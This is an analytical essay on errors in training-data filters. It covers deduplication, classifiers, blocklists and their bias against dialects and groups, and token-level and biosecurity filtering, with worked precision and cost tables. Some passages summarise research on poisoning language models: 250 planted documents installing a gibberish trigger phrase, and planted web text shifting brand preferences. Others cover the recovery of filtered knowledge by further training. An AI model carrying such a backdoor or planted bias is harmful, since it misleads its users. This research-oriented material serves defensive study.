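The score for unaltered copies in American history was 0.816. If the check found all 100 copies, as it should, it must also have flagged 45 of the 100 random pairs. The same calculation gives 16 flagged random pairs in algebra and none in sociology. To avoid such errors, *MixtureVitae* (2025), a public training set, removed common boilerplate and exam instructions from the test questions before matching.

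A filter that cuts out repeated passages can remove quotations and scripture. The Lord's Prayer has 66 words in the King James Bible, so a rule against repeats of more than 50 tokens would cut it out of sermons that quote it in full. Nobody seems to have published a count of the quotations, prayers or statutes that training sets lose this way.

Some developers avoid the loss by marking repeats instead of deleting them. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025), a collection of scanned books from Harvard's library, does this because people would use the collection for different purposes. The developers wanted to group scans of the same text despite scanning errors, but to keep a new edition with clear additions separate. They chose seven-character shingles by trial and error to reduce false matches, and reviewed 100 random groups by hand.

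*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which describes a large public collection of web text, provides the clearest measurement of a harmful removal. The collection's developers deduplicated web crawls from different years against one another, which kept about 31 billion tokens of one 2013 crawl and removed about 460 billion. They then trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text, after taking out repeats within the crawl. The model trained on the removed text performed better. The kept text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords, probably because good pages stay online for years and reappear in later crawls, while much spam appears only once.

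Most of these removals were presumably based on correct matches, and the collection should still have contained a copy of each removed page from another crawl. But when a decontamination filter deletes a review for quoting a test question, there may be no other copy.

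## Do classifiers avoid the trade-off in text?

Classifiers do not avoid the trade-off. They can catch paraphrases and entirely new documents, which text matching misses, but somebody still has to choose a threshold. In a 2026 test on medical text, when the threshold was low enough to catch 99% of the medical documents, more than half of the documents removed were not medical. The kinds of error also differ. Text matching mostly misses altered copies, while classifiers and word lists tend to repeat one mistake across a whole topic, dialect or group of people.

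### How a classifier scores a page

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) tested ways of keeping medical knowledge out of language models. The paper used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because even small models learn enough medicine to measure. The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages.

To build their filter, they had a language model label 50,000 random pages as medical or not, taking the majority of five answers for each page. A second model turned each page into an embedding of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ. Glarou and Jaggi then fitted weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b so that the score

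s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b))

came out close to 1 for medical pages and close to 0 for the rest. A paraphrase usually has a similar embedding to the original, so it should get a similar score.

A developer using a classifier needs a definition of what to remove rather than a list of known pages. Glarou and Jaggi count symptoms, treatments, human anatomy and virology as medical, but exclude psychiatry, epidemiology, pregnancy, health policy and veterinary medicine. Under these rules, removing a page about how measles spreads through a town is a false match, although another developer might want that page removed. Changing the definition would therefore eliminate some of the errors below and create others.

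### One classifier at three thresholds

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which in terms of precision P and recall R is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A filter with perfect precision that finds a tenth of its targets has an F1 of only 0.18.

At the threshold with the best F1, 0.78, Glarou and Jaggi's classifier left 15% of the medical pages in the training data. They also report results for two other thresholds, one that removes the highest-scoring 20% of the text and one that selects only the top 5%. The table shows all three as counts per 1,000 pages, on the assumption that medical pages are about as long as others. Under that assumption, the results at the other two thresholds both imply that roughly 91 pages in 1,000 are medical. The precision at the best F1 is calculated from the F1 and the 15% of medical pages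 missed.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Medical pages caught | Other pages caught | Medical pages missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of the text | 51% | 94% | 46 | 3 | 45 |
| Best F1 | 85% | 72% | 77 | 30 | 14 |
| Top 20% of the text | 99% | 45% | 90 | 110 | 1 |

Moving from the threshold with the best F1 to the 20% threshold catches 13 more medical pages but also removes 80 more non-medical ones, about six for each extra medical page. Glarou and Jaggi accepted this for filtering because a model can learn a lot from the few pages the filter misses. They used the 5% threshold instead to choose pages that they trained the model to predict badly. Training the model this way on a harmless page does more damage than filtering that page out, so they wanted high precision.

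Given a random medical page and a random non-medical page, the classifier scores the medical one higher 98% of the time. But there are ten non-medical pages for every medical one, so even if only a small share of them score high, that is still a lot of pages.

The same classifier would do much worse on a rarer target. At its best F1, it flags about 3.3% of the pages that aren't medical. If the two error rates stayed the same but only one page in 1,000 belonged to the target category, precision would fall from 72% to about 2.5%. The real share is probably even lower for something like weapons biology. On a test set in which half of the pages were medical, precision would rise to 96% and F1 to 0.90. F1 scores from different test sets are therefore a poor basis for comparing classifiers.

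The labels contain errors too. Glarou and Jaggi labelled 300 pages by hand, and the language model that labelled the training pages reached an F1 of 0.89 against their labels. Some of the classifier's apparent mistakes may therefore be mistakes by the labelling model.

### Pages that mix medical and other text

Many pages fit more than one category. Suppose a 1,000-word article about growing vegetables includes 100 words on treating food poisoning. However accurate its classifier, a filter that judges whole documents must either remove the article, losing 900 harmless words, or keep it and let 100 medical words through.

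In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They also used medicine as the target and FineWeb-Edu as the training text, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one version of their method, the model can still read the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them, so the model never sees them.

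Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, since a word like "virus" may concern medicine or computers. Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of them unusually strongly. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running this procedure on the whole training set would have taken too much computation, so they trained a smaller classifier to imitate it. That classifier reads the text in both directions, because the words that show which meaning of "virus" is intended may come after it.

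Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of the tokens. When the two kinds of filter did equal damage to a model's predictions of medical text, the token filter did less damage to its predictions of biology text.

The gap grew with model size. A 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with the placeholder method predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

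The 7,000 figure probably overstates how well token filtering works. Rathi and Radford had cleaned the medical test text with the same labelling procedure that they used to build the token filter, so the test concentrated on the kind of token the filter removes. The difference between token and document filtering was smaller on multiple-choice questions, where both brought scores on two medical exams down to about chance. It was clearer on open-ended health questions, where token filtering made answers about ten times less correct and document filtering reduced correctness less.

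Glarou and Jaggi also tried token filtering, and their results are less one-sided. In models with about a billion parameters, they compared a token filter and a document filter that each removed 20% of the text. They measured the loss, a number that rises as a model gets worse at predicting the right answer:

| Increase in loss compared with no filtering | Document filter | Token filter |
|---|---|---|
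| Medical questions | 1.27 | 3.04 |
| Biology questions | 0.44 | 1.01 |

The token filter more than doubled the damage to both medicine and biology. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford, who compared the filters at equal medical damage. The token filter's best F1 came at 9.2% of tokens, so at 20% it must have removed a good deal of text that wasn't medical. Filtering smaller pieces of text reduces the losses from mixed pages, but the filter can still remove too much.

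### Can a weak classifier make a good filter?

Good labels may be hard to get for subjects that few people understand. Rathi and Radford simulated bad labels by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though additional errors mattered less once there were already many.

As a remedy, they propose lowering the threshold until the classifier catches almost everything, accepting poor precision, and training a larger model. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 billion tokens, of which 90 billion are medical. To catch 99% of the medical text, a good classifier might have to remove 12% of the non-medical text, and a weak one 60%. Both leave 0.9 billion medical tokens. The good classifier leaves about 800 billion non-medical tokens and the weak one 364 billion, which may still be enough for a large model to learn everything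 else.

Their experiments support part of this. As they filtered more aggressively, larger models came closer to the goal of being poor at medicine and good at other subjects, but performance outside medicine also fell. The experiment varied the threshold of their best classifier and used models of up to 521 million parameters, so the conclusion about weak classifiers and much larger models is an extrapolation.

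Whether the remedy works also depends on which 60% the weak classifier removes. If it removes pages more or less at random, the remaining 364 billion tokens cover the same subjects as before. But a classifier that confuses medicine with biology could remove nearly all of the biology, and using a larger model wouldn't replace the missing text.

### A blocklist for text about AI

Some developers still use blocklists, which need less computing power than classifiers. Like a classifier, a blocklist sorts text into a category without looking for known documents. Developers set its "threshold" by choosing the words and how many of them must appear.

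Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used a filter to test whether language models behave worse after training on text about badly behaved AI. It targeted general discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters, such as the murderous computer HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data and 7.88% of the data for a later stage of training. It seems unlikely that almost a tenth of ordinary web text is about AI, so many of the flagged documents probably mention it only in passing.

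The team filled the gap by repeating some of the remaining documents, then trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on the result. After further training as an assistant, it averaged 0.48 on seven standard tests, compared with 0.49 for an unfiltered model. Scores on tests of broad knowledge and school mathematics didn't change. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of how well models handle the letters in words. Each figure comes from one training run, so differences this small may be due to chance. Before the assistant training, the filtered model chose the misaligned option in 31% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model.

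The stable test scores are good news for anyone who wants to filter, but they don't show that the blocklist was precise. The tests cover things like school science, arithmetic and following instructions, so a filter could delete every harmless history of computing and barely change the average score.

### Whose text the C4 blocklist removed

The best-known audit of a blocklist concerns C4, a collection of English web pages on which Google trained its T5 language model. C4's makers removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection without this step and compared the two versions.

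The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 7.6%, but these contained 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430. This is expected when a single listed word is enough to remove a page, since longer pages have more chances to contain one. If each word had an independent chance of 1 in 5,000 of being on the list, the rule would remove 8% of 400-word pages, 24% of 1,400-word pages and nearly every novel.

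Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into groups by topic. Only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Some of the other 69% may still have been hateful or obscene, which the list was also meant to catch. Among the identities they checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

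The blocklist removed 42% of the pages that dialect-guessing software classed as African American English and 32% of those it classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those it classed as white-aligned English.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) report counts for the two versions of C4 that imply a loss of about 37%, similar to the 42%. But they also asked three native speakers of African American English to read pages that the software had classified as that dialect. The readers found recognisable features of the dialect in 45% of the pages classified with the lowest confidence and 23% of those classified with the highest. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore partly measures how often the blocklist removes keyword spam and song lyrics, and the loss of ordinary writing in the dialect could be larger or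 smaller.

The same readers found text that the blocklist had missed, including swear words with altered spellings or asterisks in place of letters. A word list misses these variants, just as exact matching misses a slightly changed copy.

### Do newer filters make the same mistakes?

Most classifiers seem to err in the same direction, but the evidence on how much text is lost is weaker than the studies' headlines suggest.

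Deas and colleagues ran 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages. Thirteen gave lower average scores to pages classed as African American English than to pages classed as white mainstream English. But they selected the pages with the same unreliable dialect software. They used a high confidence level, at which the readers had confirmed fewer than a third of the software's classifications. Some of the filters may have correctly given low scores to keyword lists. An average score also doesn't show how many pages fall below a particular threshold.

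In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) studied mentions of people rather than dialects. They found the names of real people in samples of English web pages, looked up each person's gender and origin, and counted the mentions that seven filters would remove. The table shows their results for Western men and women.

| Filter | Mentions of men removed | Mentions of women removed |
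|---|---|---|
| The word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| A word list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Dolma collection | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Toxicity classifier used for the Pile collection | 0.21% | 0.89% |
| Google's Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Quality classifier modelled on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% |
| Quality classifier modelled on pages that Reddit users liked | 44.6% | 33.1% |

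All five filters against harmful text removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. As with DALL·E 2's image filters, the gap could come from wrongly removing harmless text or correctly removing sexual text. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which suggests that at least some of the gap comes from sexual content on the pages.

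The quality classifiers removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women, and they affect the final mixture more than the safety filters do because they remove much more text. Women made up 20.6% of the mentions of Western people before filtering. Based on the figures in the table, the C4 word list would lower that share to 20.3%, while the last quality classifier would raise it to 23.9%. Someone who audited only the safety filters would therefore conclude that filtering lowers women's share, when overall it raises it.

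However, quality classifiers can't replace safety filters. The Reddit-based one removed 45% of all the sentences but only 31% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful, which is less than removing the same number of sentences at random would have achieved. The toxicity classifiers also differ in what they flag. The one used for the Pile flagged only 36% of the sentences that the one used for Dolma flagged.

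*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) reports more dramatic numbers. Among sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged, the C4 word list flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. These figures don't show what share of all sentences about each group the list would remove. For Central Americans the list's rate was 99.3%, while a classifier trained on abusive Reddit posts flagged 0.4% of the same sentences. A rate so close to 100% may come from a few repeated phrases, so I would not read it as a measure of prejudice without seeing the sentences.

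Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged. The researchers had deliberately chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the remaining 11.5% doesn't measure the filters' precision. The students also disagreed with each other 15% of the time. Still, the result fits the older finding that word lists ignore context.

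Languages other than English raise a further problem, since developers often build a quality filter from whatever good text is available. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter that scores Somali pages by how many of their five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia. The filter gives low scores to news with many Somali names. A better-trained classifier may avoid this. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that classifiers derived from English ones did as well as classifiers built for many languages from the start, without favouring English-centred content. However, the scores shifted for languages missing from the training data, so using one threshold for every language would remove too much text in some and too little in others.

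### How the errors differ from those of matching

Suppose a developer wants to remove a web page that describes a medical procedure, along with anything else that teaches it.

| Document | Text matching | Medical classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with every tenth word changed | Often misses it | Probably flags it |
| Paraphrase | Usually misses it | Probably flags it |
| New page about the same procedure | Misses it | Probably flags it |
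| Long essay on free speech that quotes the page | Flags it | Probably leaves it |
| Report on an epidemic | Leaves it | May flag it, and thousands like it |

Most text-matching errors affect particular documents and depend on how much wording those documents share with an entry on the list. A classifier learns a general rule, so if it mistakes epidemiology for medicine once, it will probably do so again wherever the subject comes up. Matching errors can also be more common for some kinds of content. Image fingerprints falsely match faces more often than landscapes, and MinHash can falsely match any two pages that follow the same template.

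An overall error rate hides this kind of mistake. Two filters that each wrongly remove 10,000 of a million harmless pages both have a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of the million pages are in a minority dialect, a filter whose errors are random removes about 10 of them. A filter that removes 42% of the dialect pages, as the C4 blocklist apparently did, removes 420. The difference shows up only when errors on the dialect pages are counted separately.

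## How much do missed and wrongly removed items affect the trained model?

A few missed documents can affect a model far out of proportion to their share of the training data. Tens of millions of wrong removals, however, may hardly change its test scores. The number of misses a developer can tolerate depends on the filter's purpose. Possessing even one photograph of child sexual abuse is illegal, but a large language model can train on a lot of junk without getting worse.

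On YouTube, a wrong claim mostly harms one uploader and a missed copy mostly harms one copyright owner, so the total harm is roughly the number of errors times the average harm. But a model learns from all its training documents together, so the effect of each error depends on what else is in the data. If 20 web pages explain the same laboratory method, a model may still learn the method after a filter removes 19 of them. Similarly, wrongly removing 19 of 20 similar pages about the French Revolution may have little effect on what the model learns about it.

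### A two-stage filter for biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test. The researchers tried to keep language models from learning about biological threats. They targeted published research on related subjects, such as virology, as a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

The first stage was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms passed without further checks. This cleared 91.58% of about 410 million web documents.

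In the second stage, a classifier scored the remaining documents from 0 to 1. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, and a classifier trained only on those might have missed the same information in other kinds of text. So the team had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added the rewritten versions to the training examples. They set the threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removed even documents the classifier rated as very probably harmless.

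The data for a shorter final phase of training contained more science. The blocklist flagged 9.36% of its documents, and the classifier confirmed 4.96% for removal. With a threshold of 0.5, the two stages would have removed only 2.02% of the final-phase documents and 0.94% of the main training data.

On a test set, the blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision on the web was probably much lower, because more than a third of the test documents were targets. If the 0.94% is close to the true share of targets in the main data, only about one in nine documents the blocklist flagged there was a target. Using the blocklist alone would then wrongly remove about 30 million documents.

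### What the filtered models still knew

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, using different combinations of the two stages. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, after dropping 405 that other models could answer without seeing the question. In a harder version, the model did not see the four answers side by side, and the team checked which one it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% on both. The general tests included MMLU, which covers 57 school and university subjects.

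| Filter for main data / final phase | Threats, multiple choice | Threats, harder version | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None / none | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist / blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist / both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages / both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
| Both stages / blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

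The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the harder version. They still beat guessing on the multiple-choice version, but their lead was between a third and a half smaller than the unfiltered model's.

The second and third rows differ only in the final phase, where the classifier restored nearly half of the documents the blocklist had flagged. Knowledge of threats barely changed, while the MMLU score rose by 1.6 percentage points. One would expect this if most of the restored documents had been wrongly removed, but the team seems to have trained each version only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

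Another, simpler explanation for the small losses on general tests is that the team replaced the removed documents with others, including some that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so the models still trained on plenty of science. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the removals may have effects that standard tests don't measure.

### Can a model regain what the filter removed?

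Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the kind of biology papers the filter had targeted. The filter's effect lasted through up to 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens, over ten times as much training as safeguards added after the original training had withstood. The team concede that this is not much in absolute terms, but they expect finding good material to be harder than paying for the extra training, since the research papers and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to assemble.

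Glarou and Jaggi found much less resistance. Their billion-parameter model, trained on data with medical text filtered out, needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but answering a question about a virus usually requires knowing a particular fact.

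Filtering gave no protection when the prompt supplied the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models, with each question, a summary of a research paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well because they lacked the facts but could still use them when they appeared in the prompt. Filtering therefore protects less when a model can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could also find the paper without the model. Wrong removals are also less harmful, since a doctor can give the model a paper that the filter took out.

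The team also tried circuit breaking, which is applied after the main training and disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It made filtered models worse at using the supplied summaries, but no combination of defences worked when the team both trained the models further and supplied the information.

### Anthropic's filter

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect at Anthropic. The filter targeted material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed documents that scored above 0.939. It reduced a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Tests of general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and prose showed no significant loss.

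For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' two main filters removed 42% and 46% of the lead on their full set of questions, including the guessable ones. The difference between the two studies may not mean much, because Anthropic's model started with a lead of only 8.7 points and each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If that margin is a standard error, the reduction could be from about 22% to 44%. Some questions of this type can also be guessed without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions.

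Anthropic's report also shows that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to its effect on a model. Chen and colleagues tested several classifiers on sample documents. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions, reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller model trained for the task reached 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on everything, so the team tried it as a second step after the smaller model. The two-step filter did not reduce the trained model's dangerous knowledge and slightly raised its score. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sample documents, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages. They used the smaller classifier alone and did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge lost through filtering.

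Other companies have revealed less. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered its open model's training data for harmful content, and especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Stella Biderman, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work.

### How many misses does it take?

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of misses directly. They trained models with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. Because they knew the language of every story, they could choose how many Spanish stories the filter missed. Even a small share of misses quickly made the model better at Spanish. Based on their figures, a 1% miss rate left about 7 million Spanish tokens, which is a lot of training data for such a small model.

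They also trained larger models, with 254 million parameters, on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. A stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science, since these contain some biology. The table shows how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to do as well as each filtered model.

| Articles removed | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | Other subjects |
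|---|---|---|---|
| Biology only | 95% less | 7% less | 10% more |
| Biology and neighbouring sciences | 96% less | 67% less | 15% more |

The models got better at other subjects because more of their training data covered those subjects. The stricter filter hardly reduced the models' knowledge of biology any further, but it badly damaged their knowledge of neighbouring sciences. Shilov and colleagues caution that a much larger model might learn more from the biology left in other articles.

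Results for fine-tuning also suggest that misses matter more than wrong removals. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) added errors to a filter meant to separate clean examples from examples of an unwanted behaviour. In a test with dangerous medical advice, the highest rate of misses raised a score for the unwanted behaviour by 43 points, while the same rate of false positives lowered it by 9.

Misses may become more dangerous as models grow. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in their input. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.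 The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters. Suppose a model can tolerate 100 missed documents of some kind, whatever its size. If the training set and the number of such documents in it both grow twentyfold, the tolerable miss rate falls to a twentieth of what it was.

However, the planted documents differ from ordinary misses because they all demonstrated the same simple behaviour, and nothing else in the data contradicted it. Two hundred and fifty missed virology papers would contain thousands of different facts, many of them mentioned only once, so the experiment doesn't show that missing them would make a model dangerous. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text weakened the planted behaviour.

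Rathi and Radford found that their filters set larger models back further, compared with unfiltered models of the same size. This doesn't necessarily contradict the trend above, because a large filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still know more than a small filtered model.

Standard filters don't reliably catch planted text. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated outsiders adding text to other people's web pages. They estimate that the added text would reach the training data from about 0.13% of all pages. The share is this low mostly because few pages accept contributions and ordinary filters reject many pages for their format, language or quality, whether or not they contain planted text. Among pages whose extracted text included the planted text, 5.5% passed those filters,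 compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, a difference they do not consider significant. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a planted paragraph on a good page passes with the rest.

They then trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. Without planted text, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 52.5% of comparisons. This rose to 71.5% when planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, and to 63.7% when it made up 0.001%. A filter that caught 99% of the planted text would therefore have reduced its effect by only about 40%. Further training as an assistant removed most of the effect at both levels, leaving an increase of less than 3 percentage points.

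### Four goals with different tolerances

Each illegal image that the filter misses is a problem in itself, much as it is on a platform, because the image is illegal whether or not the model learned anything from it. A wrong removal loses one harmless image, which is usually easy to replace unless the filter keeps removing the same kind. This is why LAION was willing to remove tens of millions of unchecked image-text pairs along with the suspected links.

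To prevent verbatim memorisation, a developer has to limit how many copies of each passage remain in the training data. A filter with 95% recall leaves one copy of a passage that appeared 20 times, but 50 copies of one that appeared 1,000 times. The most copied passages are the most likely to survive in large numbers, and altered copies add to the total. Wrongly removing an item has little effect on the model unless it was the only copy of a text.

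A filter against **dangerous knowledge** can probably miss some documents and still work, but nobody knows how many. The number presumably depends on whether the missed documents repeat one another and whether they contain the hardest steps. A thousand missed news reports about an outbreak may matter less than one detailed laboratory manual. Wrong removals mostly damage the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, as the Wikipedia experiment shows, so a filter against weapons knowledge could make a model less useful to medical researchers without changing its average test score.

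Removing text may be less effective at preventing bad behaviour than at keeping a model from learning facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that the filtered model was easier to push into harmful answers with some prompts. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. However, removing text about badly behaved AI has made another model choose misaligned options less often, so this explanation may be too simple.

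Misses matter least when filtering for **general quality**. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared an unfiltered sample of the web with five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. The smallest model did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Documents with their words in random order still show which words tend to occur together, and adding them even helped a model of that size, as long as they didn't outnumber the real documents by eight to one.

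A miss therefore mainly wastes computing power, while a wrong removal takes away information that longer training can't restore. However, Mohri and colleagues estimate that skipping the filter on a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens might start to help only at 10³⁰ training operations, about 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train one model. Below that scale, quality filters can still be worthwhile because they save computing power.

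### How costs move the best threshold

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. For example, out of every 1,000 pages, Glarou and Jaggi's medical classifier missed about 45 and wrongly removed about 3 when it removed the top-scoring 5% of the text. It missed about 14 and wrongly removed about 30 at the threshold with the best F1 score, and missed about 1 and wrongly removed about 110 when it removed the top 20%.

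Suppose each wrong removal costs 1 unit. The first three rows of the table assume that every missed page does the same amount of harm. The last two assume that misses act together, so that the first few do most of the damage. There the harm from n missed pages per 1,000 is

H × n / (n + 5),

where H is the greatest possible harm. Five misses per 1,000 pages do half of it. All the costs are invented, and the lowest total in each row is in bold.

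| Assumption | Top 5% | Best F1 | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each miss costs 0.5 | **25.5** | 37 | 110.5 |
| Each miss costs 3 | 138 | **72** | 113 |
| Each miss costs 10 | 453 | 170 | **120** |
| Misses act together, H = 100 | **93** | 104 | 127 |
| Misses act together, H = 200 | 183 | 177 | **143** |

If each miss does separate harm, the best threshold shifts gradually as misses become more harmful relative to wrong removals. Removing the top 20% does the least total harm once a miss is worse than about six wrong removals. A developer concerned with general quality might be in the first row, and one removing illegal images would be far beyond the third.

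If misses act together, the threshold with the highest F1 score is never the best choice of the three, whatever the value of H. Going from 45 misses to 14 prevents little harm, because the remaining 14 pages can teach the model most of the same things. The top 5% is the best choice up to an H of about 146, and the top 20% is the best above that. Planted text seems to fit this case better than the first three rows, since Graf and colleagues found that a hundredth of the text still had more than half the effect. Nobody has measured how harm grows with the number of missed pages for ordinary dangerous knowledge in a large model.

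Developers may also be able to make each miss less harmful. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of their model for the unwanted subject. Documents labelled as unwanted could change only that part, which the team deleted after training. When the unwanted subject was Spanish, unlabelled Spanish stories mostly changed the same part, so deleting it also removed much of what the model had learned from them. When the labels missed 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, the final model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million tokens. On Wikipedia, the method reduced knowledge of biology slightly more than either filter did. But it also set the model back by the equivalent of 5% of its training compute on general subjects and 38% on the neighbouring sciences, and nobody has shown that it works in a model with billions of parameters.

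## Can wrong filtering decisions on training data be found and reversed?

Developers can estimate how often a training-data filter errs, but few individual mistakes are found, and fully reversing one requires retraining the model. YouTube relies largely on uploaders to find Content ID's mistakes, but nobody tells authors when a filter drops their web pages from a training set.

### Content ID's steps and their counterparts

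| Step in Content ID | Nearest counterpart for training data |
|---|---|
| YouTube tells the uploader about a claim | None for a page collected from the web |
| The notice names the work and the claimant | Developers can log the rule, score or matching reference, but outsiders seldom see the log |
| The uploader disputes the claim | Copyright owners can complain that a developer used their work, but there is no usual way to complain about a removal |
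| The claim lapses if the claimant doesn't answer within 30 days | None |
| YouTube restores the video | The developer adds the document to the next training set |

Authors would probably report few wrong removals through a complaints form. A wrongly filtered essay stays on its author's website, and the author may even be glad that no model learned from it. Wrong removals hurt the model's users, such as a doctor who gets a worse answer about a virus, and those users can't trace the answer to a filter. Even on YouTube, where uploaders lose viewers when their videos disappear, they dispute only about one claim in 200.

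Copyright owners have a reason to complain about misses, but they often lack evidence. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over the alleged use of its articles to train and run the chatbot Gemini. An adviser to the EU's highest court found no evidence that Google had trained on the articles, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

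### What a trained model can't give back

If a developer wrongly removes a document, they can add it to a later round of training, or a user can paste it into the prompt. Wrongly keeping a document is harder to correct, because training spreads its influence over billions of parameters that other documents also shaped. Deleting the file does not change the finished model.

The exact way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it, and even that may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues retrained their model without passages it had memorised, the new model could still complete about 40% of them, mostly because near-copies remained in the data.

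Developers can plan ahead to reduce the computation that retraining takes. If they split the data into 20 parts, train a separate model on each and combine the models' answers, removing one document means retraining only one model. But each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, and removing 20 documents scattered at random would mean retraining about 13 of the models.

Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model so that it predicts the unwanted text badly. They take much less computation, but it is hard to tell whether the model has lost the knowledge or merely fails to produce it under ordinary prompts. Developers can also check each answer against protected texts before the user sees it. This can stop a model from reproducing a song's lyrics, but it requires another matching threshold, with its own misses and false matches.

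### Estimating errors without complaints

An auditor can estimate both kinds of error by drawing random documents from the removed pile and the kept pile. People then label the documents without knowing which pile each came from. If x of the n documents labelled from a pile of N are target documents, the pile contains roughly N × x / n targets.

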